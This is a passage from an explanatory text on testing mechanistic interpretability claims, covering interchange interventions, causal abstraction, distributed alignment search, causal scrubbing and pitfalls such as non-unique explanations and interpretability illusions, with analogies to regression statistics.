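One part of w, the *virtual weight*, does stay the same. It is the strength of the direct connection between two features through the residual stream, without any attention head. Ameisen and colleagues hoped to use virtual weights as a general map of the model, but many of the largest ones connect features that are never active together and so have no effect on any output. The researchers therefore multiplied each virtual weight by the source feature's average activation, with each case counted in proportion to the target's activation.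 A virtual weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0, and one of 0.5 becomes 1 if that average is 2.

The adjusted weights were easier to interpret, but they depend on the texts used in the average, just as a regression fitted to a curved relationship depends on which cases are in the data. They also miss suppression. If one feature always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is 0.

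The map worked best for two-digit addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could check all 10,000 problems. In Haiku, one route estimates the sum while another finds its last digit, partly through features for pairs such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which connect to features for sums ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features on 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit.

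Most tasks have no such complete list of inputs, and a feature can be too specific to be active on all of a task's inputs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A "say during" step in one graph may therefore involve different features from the same step in another.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured this problem on six tasks and five models by extracting a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the figure was between 78% and 89%, but those circuits were hardly specific to their task, since ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. Features from sparse autoencoders, tested on one model,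 were only slightly more consistent than neurons.

The 200 neurons for verb agreement show that a fixed set can work across examples. Arora and colleagues chose them using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs, but all the sentences followed a few simple templates. For more varied text, a researcher who wants to describe a task rather than one prompt has to trace many prompts and count how often each step recurs. A single attribution graph has no equivalent of a regression's standard error, which reflects how much the cases vary.

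## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

Labels in circuits and attribution graphs, such as "Texas" or "name mover", mostly come from people looking at what activates each part. Patching a part shows that it affects the output, but not which computation it performs. To test that, researchers can write down a complete algorithm, use it to predict the exact result of a patch, and check whether the network's output matches. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers start with an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network.

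### Predicting the result of a patch

Suppose a network always adds three numbers, a, b and c, correctly. It might first compute S = a + b and then add c, or start with b + c. We can't tell which from its outputs. A linear regression of the output on a, b and c gives three coefficients of 1 and a perfect fit in both cases.

An *interchange intervention* can distinguish the two algorithms. It is a form of activation patching that uses a *base* input and a *source* input. Suppose we think certain activations hold S. We run the network on the source (4, 5, 6), where S is 9, and copy those activations into a run on the base (1, 2, 3). If we are right, the network adds the base's c to the source's S and outputs 9 + 3 = 12, instead of its usual 6.

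However, an output of 12 would not show that the network adds a and b first. If the activations hold b + c instead, the network adds the base's a to the source's 11, which also gives 12. All three numbers are 3 higher in the source than in the base, so replacing any two raises the output by 6. A better source, such as (2, 4, 7), raises a, b and c by different amounts.

| What the copied activations hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
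|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 8 |
| c | 9 | 10 |
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |

With the second source, each hypothesis predicts a different output. The experimenter has to choose such pairs, much as a regression needs cases in which two correlated inputs diverge.

Even an output of 9 doesn't prove that the network has already added a and b. The copied activations might hold the two numbers separately, and later layers might add them. To check this, we can look for a smaller part of those activations that carries only a. Copying just that part would give an output of 7. If the activations hold only the sum, no such part exists.

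### Causal abstraction

The general theory behind this test is *causal abstraction*, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The proposed algorithm is a causal model with equations such as S = a + b and output = S + c. An *alignment* assigns a set of activations to each of its variables, and a map, τ, translates the values of those activations into values of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i that the map covers,

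τ(network run on x with i) = algorithm run on τ(x) with τ(i)

Here τ(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The left side is the result of intervening on the network and then translating, and the right side is the result of translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. In the example with source (2, 4, 7), the intervention on the algorithm sets S to 6 and gives 6 + 3 = 9, so the patched network must also output 9.

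The map is usually obvious for inputs and outputs. For S, researchers assign each activation pattern that occurs the value of S for the input that produced it. If two inputs with different values of S produce the same pattern, no consistent map exists and the hypothesis fails immediately. Patterns that no input produces have no assigned value. Interchange interventions avoid this problem for the aligned activations because they copy those activations from real runs.

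Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task called *hierarchical equality*. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for the task checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The researchers built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, with three possible shapes in each of four positions. That gives 81 inputs and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources, one for each pair. The network and the algorithm agreed in every case.

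Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this well, so researchers measure *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's ÷ all swaps tested

If the base and source are always the same input, the score is how often the network's ordinary outputs match the algorithm's. The score also has to be compared with chance. In a balanced true-or-false task, the output after a meaningless swap matches the algorithm's about half the time, so a score of 0.5 is no evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

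### Distributed alignment search

The aligned activations need not be whole neurons. In Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the opening example is a network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two neurons,

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Only p = q = 1 reaches that level, with a sum of 1.88.

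The base input (p = 0, q = 1) gives activations of (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (p = q = 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). If h₁ holds p, copying its value from the source to the base should replace the base's p and make the output "true". But the copy gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

The algorithm is right, but the alignment is wrong because each neuron mixes p and q. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals p. If we patch only the direction (0.94, 0.34), the activations become (0.60, 1.28) and the network outputs "true". Rotating the two axes by 20 degrees puts p and q on separate axes.

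*Distributed alignment search* learns such a rotation from examples:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy.
2. Use the algorithm to label pairs of inputs with the output that a swap should give. For S, the base (1, 2, 3) and source (2, 4, 7) get the label 9.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both sets of activations. Replace the first k rotated numbers of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
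4. Compare the output with the label, and use gradient descent to adjust the rotation. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many pairs, measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new ones.

The swap in step 3 changes the activations to

h_new = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base)

where R contains the k directions as rows, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. In the example above, R is the single row (0.94, 0.34).

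Researchers originally had to try several values of k, the size of the subspace, by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns k along with the rotation, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

### Two perfect scores

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, with random lists of numbers as the objects. It solved the task perfectly, even for objects it had not seen. They then tested whether the network carried out any of three algorithms, which would all solve the task perfectly but compute different intermediate values. The table gives the best scores for the first layer.

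| Variables in the algorithm | Learned rotation | Groups of whole neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A researcher who searched only for groups of neurons would probably have rejected the obvious algorithm. In later layers, the scores for both equalities fell to at most 0.67 and then 0.53, presumably because the network had begun to combine the two equalities.

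Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the network had compared the two objects in the left pair or just stored both. They searched within the left-equality subspace for a smaller subspace that carried the first object's identity. The score was about 0.51, so they found the result of the comparison but not the object's identity.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model tested on pairs of sentences. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether there is a negation. Distributed alignment search found both variables in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, with a score of 1.00. But the subspace for the relation between the words could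 be split into one part for each word, with a score of up to 0.98. BERT had stored "taxi" and "car", and the swap worked because later layers could still compare them. Without the extra check, the perfect score would have suggested that BERT had already compared the words by the ninth layer.

These scores are somewhat optimistic. Each is the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs used to train the rotation, and a rotation of BERT's 768 activations has 294,528 free parameters to fit to those pairs. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) instead scored its alignments on pairs held out from training.

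As a control, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to untrained networks that performed at chance. The method could not raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take this as a sign that the search cannot create entirely new behaviour from random structure. It also means a score above chance is weaker evidence in a very wide network.

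### Which maps to allow

Whether a network carries out an algorithm can depend on which translations of its activations we accept. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit for hierarchical equality, the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects either both match or both don't. The circuit computes whether the left pair matches and, separately, the final answer from all four objects. No part of it computes whether the right pair matches. But we can define a variable that is true when the circuit's two results agree, which happens exactly when the right pair matches. With this definition, the circuit becomes an exact translation of the obvious algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the results.

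The translation requires strange interventions. To change the left equality without changing the right one, we have to overwrite the value for the left pair and also replace the function that computes the final answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define carrying out an algorithm relative to a stated class of maps. Rotations are a modest class, and they were enough for the trained network. If the maps are unrestricted, the test can be uninformative, as the next section explains.

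Considering only rotations may also miss some of the ways networks store information. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store symbols in a form that no rotation separates. As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether changing a variable alters the output as predicted. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, introduced a related test of whether the output survives all the changes that shouldn't matter under the proposed algorithm.

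If certain activations hold only S = a + b, then copying them from a run on (2, 1, 9) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should leave the output at 6, because S is 3 in both runs. If they hold b + c, the output becomes 1 + 10 = 11. As before, some swaps can't distinguish the two hypotheses. With (2, 1, 4) as the source, b + c is 5 in both runs, so the output stays at 6 under either hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing makes many such swaps in the same run. Suppose a network has to decide whether either of the first two of three numbers is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results, while part C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure works backwards from the output:

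1. Replace D's value with one from a random input that has the same answer.
2. To compute that value, take A from another random input on which the first number gives the same result. With 8 in place of 5, for example, the number is still above 3. Do the same for B and the second number.
3. Take C, and everything else that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, from unrelated random inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. Researchers place the result on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance when its outputs are randomly matched to inputs.

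Redwood's researchers tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Their basic hypothesis was that only three attention heads pass important information directly to the output. Two check that the string starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of open and closed brackets. The third checks that, reading from the right, open brackets never outnumber closed ones. Swaps based on this hypothesis recovered 93% of performance. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. Adding details of how the heads get their information lowered the recovered performance to 88% for the two counting heads, 84% for the third head, and 72% for all three together.

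An incomplete hypothesis can also pass the test. An earlier version of the basic hypothesis left out the check that the string starts with an opening bracket, and it still recovered 88%. Strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets often start with an opening one, so most swaps allowed under the earlier version were also allowed under the better one.

The method was most useful for a two-layer language model that continues repeated text, for example by predicting B after "A B … A". A simple, widely repeated account of the heads responsible recovered 35%. A revised account that allowed information to flow along more paths recovered 86%.

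A score of 72% is hard to interpret. In the bracket experiment, the scrubbed model's average penalty for wrong predictions was about twice that of always guessing the base rate of balanced strings. The scale made this result look good because its zero point is a very confident classifier with randomly shuffled answers, which does far worse than guessing the base rate. One of the researchers later regretted thinking they knew how to interpret such numbers, and proposed judging explanations by how useful they are, such as whether they help someone construct inputs that fool the model. The low scores helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later.

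Causal scrubbing also can't test a claim about a property that only one input in the dataset has, because no other input can replace it. The computation it requires can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, because the procedure visits each part once for every path from that part to the output.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also point out that causal scrubbing, unlike their own method, uses the algorithm only to choose which inputs are interchangeable and never intervenes on it. It therefore doesn't check what the network would do if S changed from 3 to 6, which an interchange intervention tests directly.

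### Algorithms that fit some inputs

An interchange intervention accuracy of 70% is also hard to interpret. The network might follow the algorithm on most inputs and do something else on the rest. If a swap works only when the network follows the algorithm on both inputs, 70% would mean that the algorithm holds for about 84% of inputs, since 0.84² is about 0.7. But the failures could also be spread evenly across inputs, in which case the algorithm may be a misleading description of what the network does on any of them.

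Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) encountered this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using the addition task above. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, and searched each layer for a, b, c and their four possible sums.

Up to layer 4, a, b and c could be found separately, so the network need not have added anything by then. By layer 11, only the total remained. Between these layers, no partial sum fitted all inputs. The sum a + b fitted better than b + c or a + c, probably because GPT-2 has no access to c while processing b.

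The total, a + b + c, scored 100% at every layer, including the early ones where the three numbers were still separate. Copying a subspace that holds all three determines the answer, whether or not the network has added them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call this the trivial model, since its perfect score doesn't show the order in which the network adds the numbers.

Their solution is a *combined causal model*, which assigns different inputs to different algorithms. As an illustration, they describe a model that computes a + b first when a is at most 3, b + c first when a is from 4 to 6, and the total in one step when a is larger. To find real groups, they:

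1. test swaps in both directions between every two inputs, for each candidate algorithm;
2. collect, for each algorithm, as many inputs as possible while keeping the accuracy of swaps within the group above a chosen threshold;
3. keep the largest group, remove its inputs and repeat;
4. assign any remaining inputs to the trivial model.

The *strength* of the explanation is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while using a single detailed algorithm for all inputs gives full strength but is often wrong.

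Combining algorithms improved this trade-off in layer 7 of the addition network, mainly at accuracy thresholds of 90% and above. It also clearly helped in a second GPT-2, trained to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", a task with 64 possible inputs. At a threshold of 100%, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, single algorithms already covered every input, so combining them had no benefit.

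The same swaps determine both the groups and the score, a problem that honest causal forests avoid by using separate data for the two steps. The search also produces a list of inputs for each algorithm but no rule for deciding which algorithm applies. A rule, such as one based on the size of *a*, would make the explanation much easier to test on new inputs.

A few exceptions needn't count against a simple algorithm. Suppose a network gives the wrong answer for one pair of different objects because it treats them as equal. An algorithm with a special case for that pair would match the network perfectly, but Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler equality algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us describe the exception as a mistake.

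### What the analyst has to supply

In distributed alignment search, the researcher supplies the algorithm and its variables, much as an analyst supplies the form of a regression equation, and gradient descent finds the rotation. Neither method's fitting step can add a variable that nobody proposed. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* lists this as a clear limitation, because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses can miss the structure that is there.

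A wrong model can also fit well in both, as 2.4X + 2.4Z² did in the world with the curved confounder. For a similar case inside a network, take one that receives two positive numbers and computes

u = max(0, x₁ − x₂), v = max(0, x₂ − x₁), output = ½(x₁ + x₂ + u + v)

The network always outputs the larger number, so a natural hypothesis is that it checks which number is larger and then copies it. This hypothesis fits every output, and a probe can read which number is larger from u and v without error.

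An interchange intervention exposes the mistake. For the base (1, 4), u is 0, v is 3 and the output is 4. For the source (5, 3), u is 2 and v is 0, which would mean "the first number is larger" under the proposed algorithm. Copying these values into the base run should then make the network output the base's first number, 1. It outputs ½(1 + 4 + 2 + 0) = 3.5, which is neither number, because the network adds half the difference to the average instead of copying the larger number.

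An analyst with only observational data can't run this kind of test on a regression, because it requires setting an intermediate variable to a value that doesn't match the other inputs. Even in a network, the result applies only to the variables and maps tested. A swap may fail because the proposed algorithm is wrong, or only because the researcher looked in the wrong layer or direction, as with h₁ in the "p and q" network.

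For a complex task, nobody may be able to write down a plausible algorithm to test. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, and check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. A score close to 1 means the activations are about equally similar in both comparisons, which suggests that the two networks use the same algorithm.

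Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers they had built to follow six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the indirect-object task, scores averaged at least 0.73 within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. A researcher could use a high score between two models to study the smaller one in place of the larger, but would still have to propose an algorithm for the smaller model and test it.

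## Checking for false and non-unique explanations

A circuit or algorithm can pass the tests described so far and still misdescribe the network, or it can be one of thousands that pass equally well. Linear regression has similar weaknesses, but its users have long had standard errors, null hypotheses and rules for choosing controls to help detect them. Interpretability researchers began developing equivalents only in the last few years.

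### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. In the main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking the answers, and 85 circuits made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to describe the units in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as "and" and "or". On average, 536 descriptions per circuit were consistent with the activations, for a total of 45,543.

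A single unit can have several descriptions. Suppose its activation is x₁ + x₂, which is 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible inputs. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the unit computes "or". If we count only those above 1.5, it computes "and".

Starting from an algorithm also produced more than one explanation. The researchers tested two algorithms for XOR, and both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, meaning that they predicted the result of every swap. There were 159 ways to align the two algorithms with the network's units, so the test did not determine which algorithm the network used or which units implemented it.

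As the hidden layers of similar networks grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. These circuit counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because adding a harmless connection to a valid circuit produces another valid one, but the disagreement between the two rival algorithms is real.

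Collinear inputs cause the same problem in regression. If X₁ and X₂ are always equal, the formulas 2X₁, 2X₂ and X₁ + X₂ fit equally well, however much data there is. When the inputs are only nearly equal, the analyst can detect the problem from the large standard errors, but a researcher who stops at the first perfect circuit has no similar sign that other circuits may fit equally well.

An experimenter could tell the three formulas apart by changing X₁ alone, and this kind of experiment is always possible in a network. When either of two parts is enough, as in the earlier max(a, b) example, each part alone forms a circuit that makes no mistakes, but neither circuit includes the redundancy. Patching the parts one at a time and then together reveals it.

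*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and recommends more varied interventions as the main remedy. It contrasts overdetermination with underspecification, where many explanations fit because the evidence is only predictive, as when many different probes fit the same activations. The main remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. If several explanations still fit, researchers should report all of them.

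Preferring the simplest explanation only partly helps us choose between explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* asks whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more unit. Someone who only wants to control the network may not need to choose, since any explanation that predicts the effects of the planned interventions will do. The choice matters when we predict behaviour in untested conditions, where explanations that matched on every test can give different predictions.

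### Maps that make any algorithm fit

When researchers allow more flexible maps from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, more rival explanations fit the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it if researchers allow any map.

The addition task from the previous section roughly illustrates the argument. Suppose a network computes b + c first and then adds a, but we want to support the false explanation that it computes S = a + b first. Each input produces different activations, so a flexible enough map can recover a, b and c from them and convert these into S and a second variable that holds the remaining information. We then copy S = 6 from the source input (2, 4, 7) into a run on the base input (1, 2, 3). The algorithm predicts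 an output of 6 + 3 = 9. The map has to turn the altered variables back into activations, and it can produce any activations that lead to an output of 9. The network then outputs 9 as predicted, but only because the map did the addition.

The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
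3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task. Otherwise, its output would be wrong even when a swap changes nothing.

Sutter and colleagues then used reversible neural networks to check whether such maps can be learned in practice, again on the hierarchical equality task. With rotations, the score for the obvious algorithm again fell in the later layers. This drop had seemed to show where the network combined the two comparisons. With the reversible networks, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so this evidence disappeared. One algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, still scored only about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their maps.

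On hierarchical equality, the most flexible map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights. For the indirect-object task, the algorithm's only variable was the order in which the two names appear. Flexible maps gave this algorithm a score of 100% on untrained language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. This result goes beyond what the theorem guarantees, because these models cannot do the task at all.

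The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect scores before, during and after that point. Scores with rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. This makes rotations seem more informative, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally.

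Sutter and colleagues partly agree with the objection that such maps merely overfit, as a regression does when it has as many coefficients as cases. They call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. Maps they trained on sentences with one set of names scored low on sentences with other names but did well on new sentences with the familiar names. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have missed the problem, so researchers need test inputs that differ in kind from the ones used to fit the map.

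Another reply is to restrict the maps. Decades ago, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem, arguing that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues state the class of maps they allow, which makes the claim precise but leaves open which class to choose. An analyst faces a milder version of this choice when deciding which curves and interactions to allow in a regression.

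### Patches that use a dormant pathway

Limiting the maps to single directions does not remove every false result. Suppose a concept c is either −1 or 1, and a layer has three units: w = c, u = 2c and v = 0. The output is w + v, so it normally equals c and comes from w. Nothing later in the network depends on u.

A researcher could take a run with c = −1 and patch in the value from a run with c = 1 along the direction halfway between u and v. This adds 2 to both units, so u goes from −2 to 0 and v goes from 0 to 2. The output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, exactly as if the concept had changed. The researcher might conclude that the network stores the concept along this direction and uses it from there, even though the patch did not change w.

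Makelov and colleagues described this effect in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. The patch combines a direction u, which differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output, with a direction v, which affects the output but is normally inactive. In the example, patching the two units separately exposes the illusion. Neither patch changes the output, because the output doesn't depend on u and v is 0 in both runs. Another warning sign is that v = 2 never occurs in a normal run.

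Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop causal abstraction, is an author of both papers. The reply's main counterargument, as summarized in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), is that a genuine representation can also lie partly along directions that have no effect on later layers. For example, suppose instead that u = v = c and the output is v. The direction halfway between u and v includes u, which has no effect, but the network does use the concept stored along that direction. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Wu and colleagues also argued that the explanations remain useful for predicting and controlling the model.

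The counterargument shows that an inactive component is not enough to prove an illusion. But a successful patch may still not reveal how the network normally works, even if it is useful for control. In the two toy networks, patching v alone settles this, because it has no effect in the first and the full effect in the second.

*Parasite Features* shows that the problem can arise without a dormant pathway. English verbs agree with the subject's number but not its gender, so "the man" and "the woman" both take "is". Sutter and colleagues trained a map under which the subject's gender seemed to control the verb. When they swapped in the feature from a sentence about a woman, the language model Pythia-1B shifted towards plural verbs such as "are". The model's activations differ by gender along one direction, while another direction, normally used for plural subjects, controls the verb. The map,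 a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two dimensions, joined these two directions. Rotations alone worked less well, but Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also create false features under stricter conditions.

The gender result is clearly implausible, but the same thing can happen with a plausible hypothesis. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. If so, swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had found no such variable using rotations. With the slightly more flexible map, the swaps worked well, and a researcher might have accepted the hypothesis without checking further.

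Sutter and colleagues also moved prompts to many points in the two-dimensional space that the map had found and recorded how the output changed. For subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the matching verb forms. But for the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In a second check, they removed both dimensions from the activations. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. The model therefore hardly needs these dimensions to add, unless other parts make up for the loss, as backup heads can.

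### Structure in random networks

The "dead salmon" paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If we test 1,000 regions where nothing is happening and accept every result with a p-value below 0.05, we should expect about 50 false findings.

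*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a randomly initialized BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Many of the network's activation patterns correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove most or all of the correlations. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss because it isn't due to chance. Random layers preserve information about the words in a review, so a probe can still use the difference between "superb" and "dreadful". The paper also cites work that found apparently meaningful sparse-autoencoder features in random transformers.

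The check is to run the whole procedure on several copies of the network with random weights and compare the scores. The TabPFN study used such a control for its decoder. Suppose a probe reaches 85% accuracy on a trained network, while on 20 random copies it averages 65% and never exceeds 70%. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

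which is 1/21, or about 0.048. The size of the effect also changes. Compared with guessing, the probe gained 35 percentage points, but training the network accounts for only 20 of them. By the same standard, the perfect scores on untrained language models leave nothing for training to explain.

Other controls are narrower. Randomizing a single block tests whether that block's training matters, and shuffling the labels tests how much the probe can memorize. These checks take little compute because they don't require retraining the network.

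Beating a random network is a low bar, as the paper acknowledges. It shows that training made a difference, but many incompatible explanations can clear it. The paper therefore proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, which explanations they would allow, and how they measure error. The error of an explanation e is then

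L(e) = the average, over the questions q, of D(network's true answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the disagreement between two answers. A question might be "What would the output be if we set this activation to 3?" Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case. There the questions are swaps, D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, and the accuracy is 1 − L(e).

This distinguishes four problems that often occur together. If even the best allowed explanation has a large error, the allowed class is too narrow. If the best explanation changes with the choice of prompts or the random seed, there is too much noise, and researchers should report an interval. If several explanations share the lowest error, the explanation is not identified, and collecting more answers to the same questions won't help. Asking fewer questions won't help either, because any explanation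 that answered all the questions perfectly will also answer the remaining ones perfectly. Finally, L(e) may measure something other than what the claim is about, as when a researcher uses a probe's accuracy to argue that the network computes a concept.

A narrow interval does not rule out the last two problems. A regression that leaves out a confounder can have a narrow interval around the wrong effect. Similarly, resampling the prompts could give a faithfulness score of 87% a very narrow interval without showing whether another circuit would score just as well.

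Mechanistic researchers may object that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it, not to fit a convenient summary. The paper argues that this makes identification more important, because finding the true algorithm requires evidence that rules out the others. It does not apply this requirement to exploratory work, which produces hypotheses rather than testing them.

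### The Causal Abstraction Error

To test which metrics can be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, researchers need systems whose correct explanation they already know. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such systems, including a simulated gas that follows the gas laws, a population of predators and prey, a 1970s microprocessor, and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they built invalid versions by altering the system, the explanation or the map between them. They then tested over thirty metrics.

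Some metrics compare only ordinary outputs, and others compare sensitivity to inputs or the information in internal states. None of these reliably separated the valid explanations from the invalid ones. Metrics based on interventions did best, but most of them still failed to detect some errors.

The metric that passed every test was the researchers' own, the *Causal Abstraction Error* (CAE). In its basic form, it is

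CAE = the average of D(Y in the algorithm under an intervention, τ(Y in the network under the matching intervention))

Here Y is one or more of the algorithm's variables, τ is the map from activations to those variables, and D again measures disagreement. A valid explanation should score close to 0. The interventions are random and can set several variables at once. Some also overwrite the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, which should change nothing if those parts are irrelevant.

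The last step matters most when the omitted parts normally cancel out. Suppose a network has three internal units, a, p and q, each either 0 or 1. It outputs a if p and q are equal, and the opposite of a if they differ. In normal runs, p and q are always equal, so someone might propose that the network copies a to the output. Every intervention on a alone supports this proposal, and the error is 0. If half of the tests also set p and q at random, p and q differ in half of those tests. The proposal predicts the wrong output each time they differ, so the CAE is ½ × ½ = 0.25. Méloux and colleagues required a score of at most 0.10 for valid explanations and at least 0.15 for invalid ones, so the proposal fails.

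Six small experiments tested how much this adds, each using an explanation with a subtle flaw. Interchange intervention accuracy, which compares only outputs, detected two of the six flaws. The CAE detected four without the perturbation of omitted parts and all six with it. The purely observational metrics failed, but this is less informative because the researchers chose flaws that either leave ordinary behaviour unchanged or appear only under particular interventions.

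For most of the systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation, but rare errors take more. In the compiled transformer, which ranks the numbers in a list, one false explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed to detect it grew in proportion to the length of the list. We need 44 random tests for a 95% chance of finding an error that affects 1 input in 15, and about 3,000 for one that affects 1 in 1,000, regardless of the network's size.

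A low CAE does not prove that an explanation is true. The metric does not test the map, so a false explanation can pass if its map is elaborate enough, as with interchange interventions. In the benchmark, the researchers built all the maps by hand, and the only neural network was compiled rather than trained. Overwriting the omitted parts with random values can also put a network in a state that no input produces. In the example, p and q never differ in a normal run, so "the output copies a" describes the normal behaviour correctly but not the mechanism. Whether a researcher needs to describe the behaviour or the mechanism depends on the claim.

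### How to word a claim

Many of these problems would do less harm if papers claimed only what their experiments support. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models. For each claim, they compared the level of Pearl's ladder implied by the wording with the level the method can reach. The wording of about half of the claims could suggest more than the evidence supports. Typical cases were patching experiments said to reveal "the circuit" for a behaviour, probes described with causal verbs, and results from one set of prompts stated as general facts.

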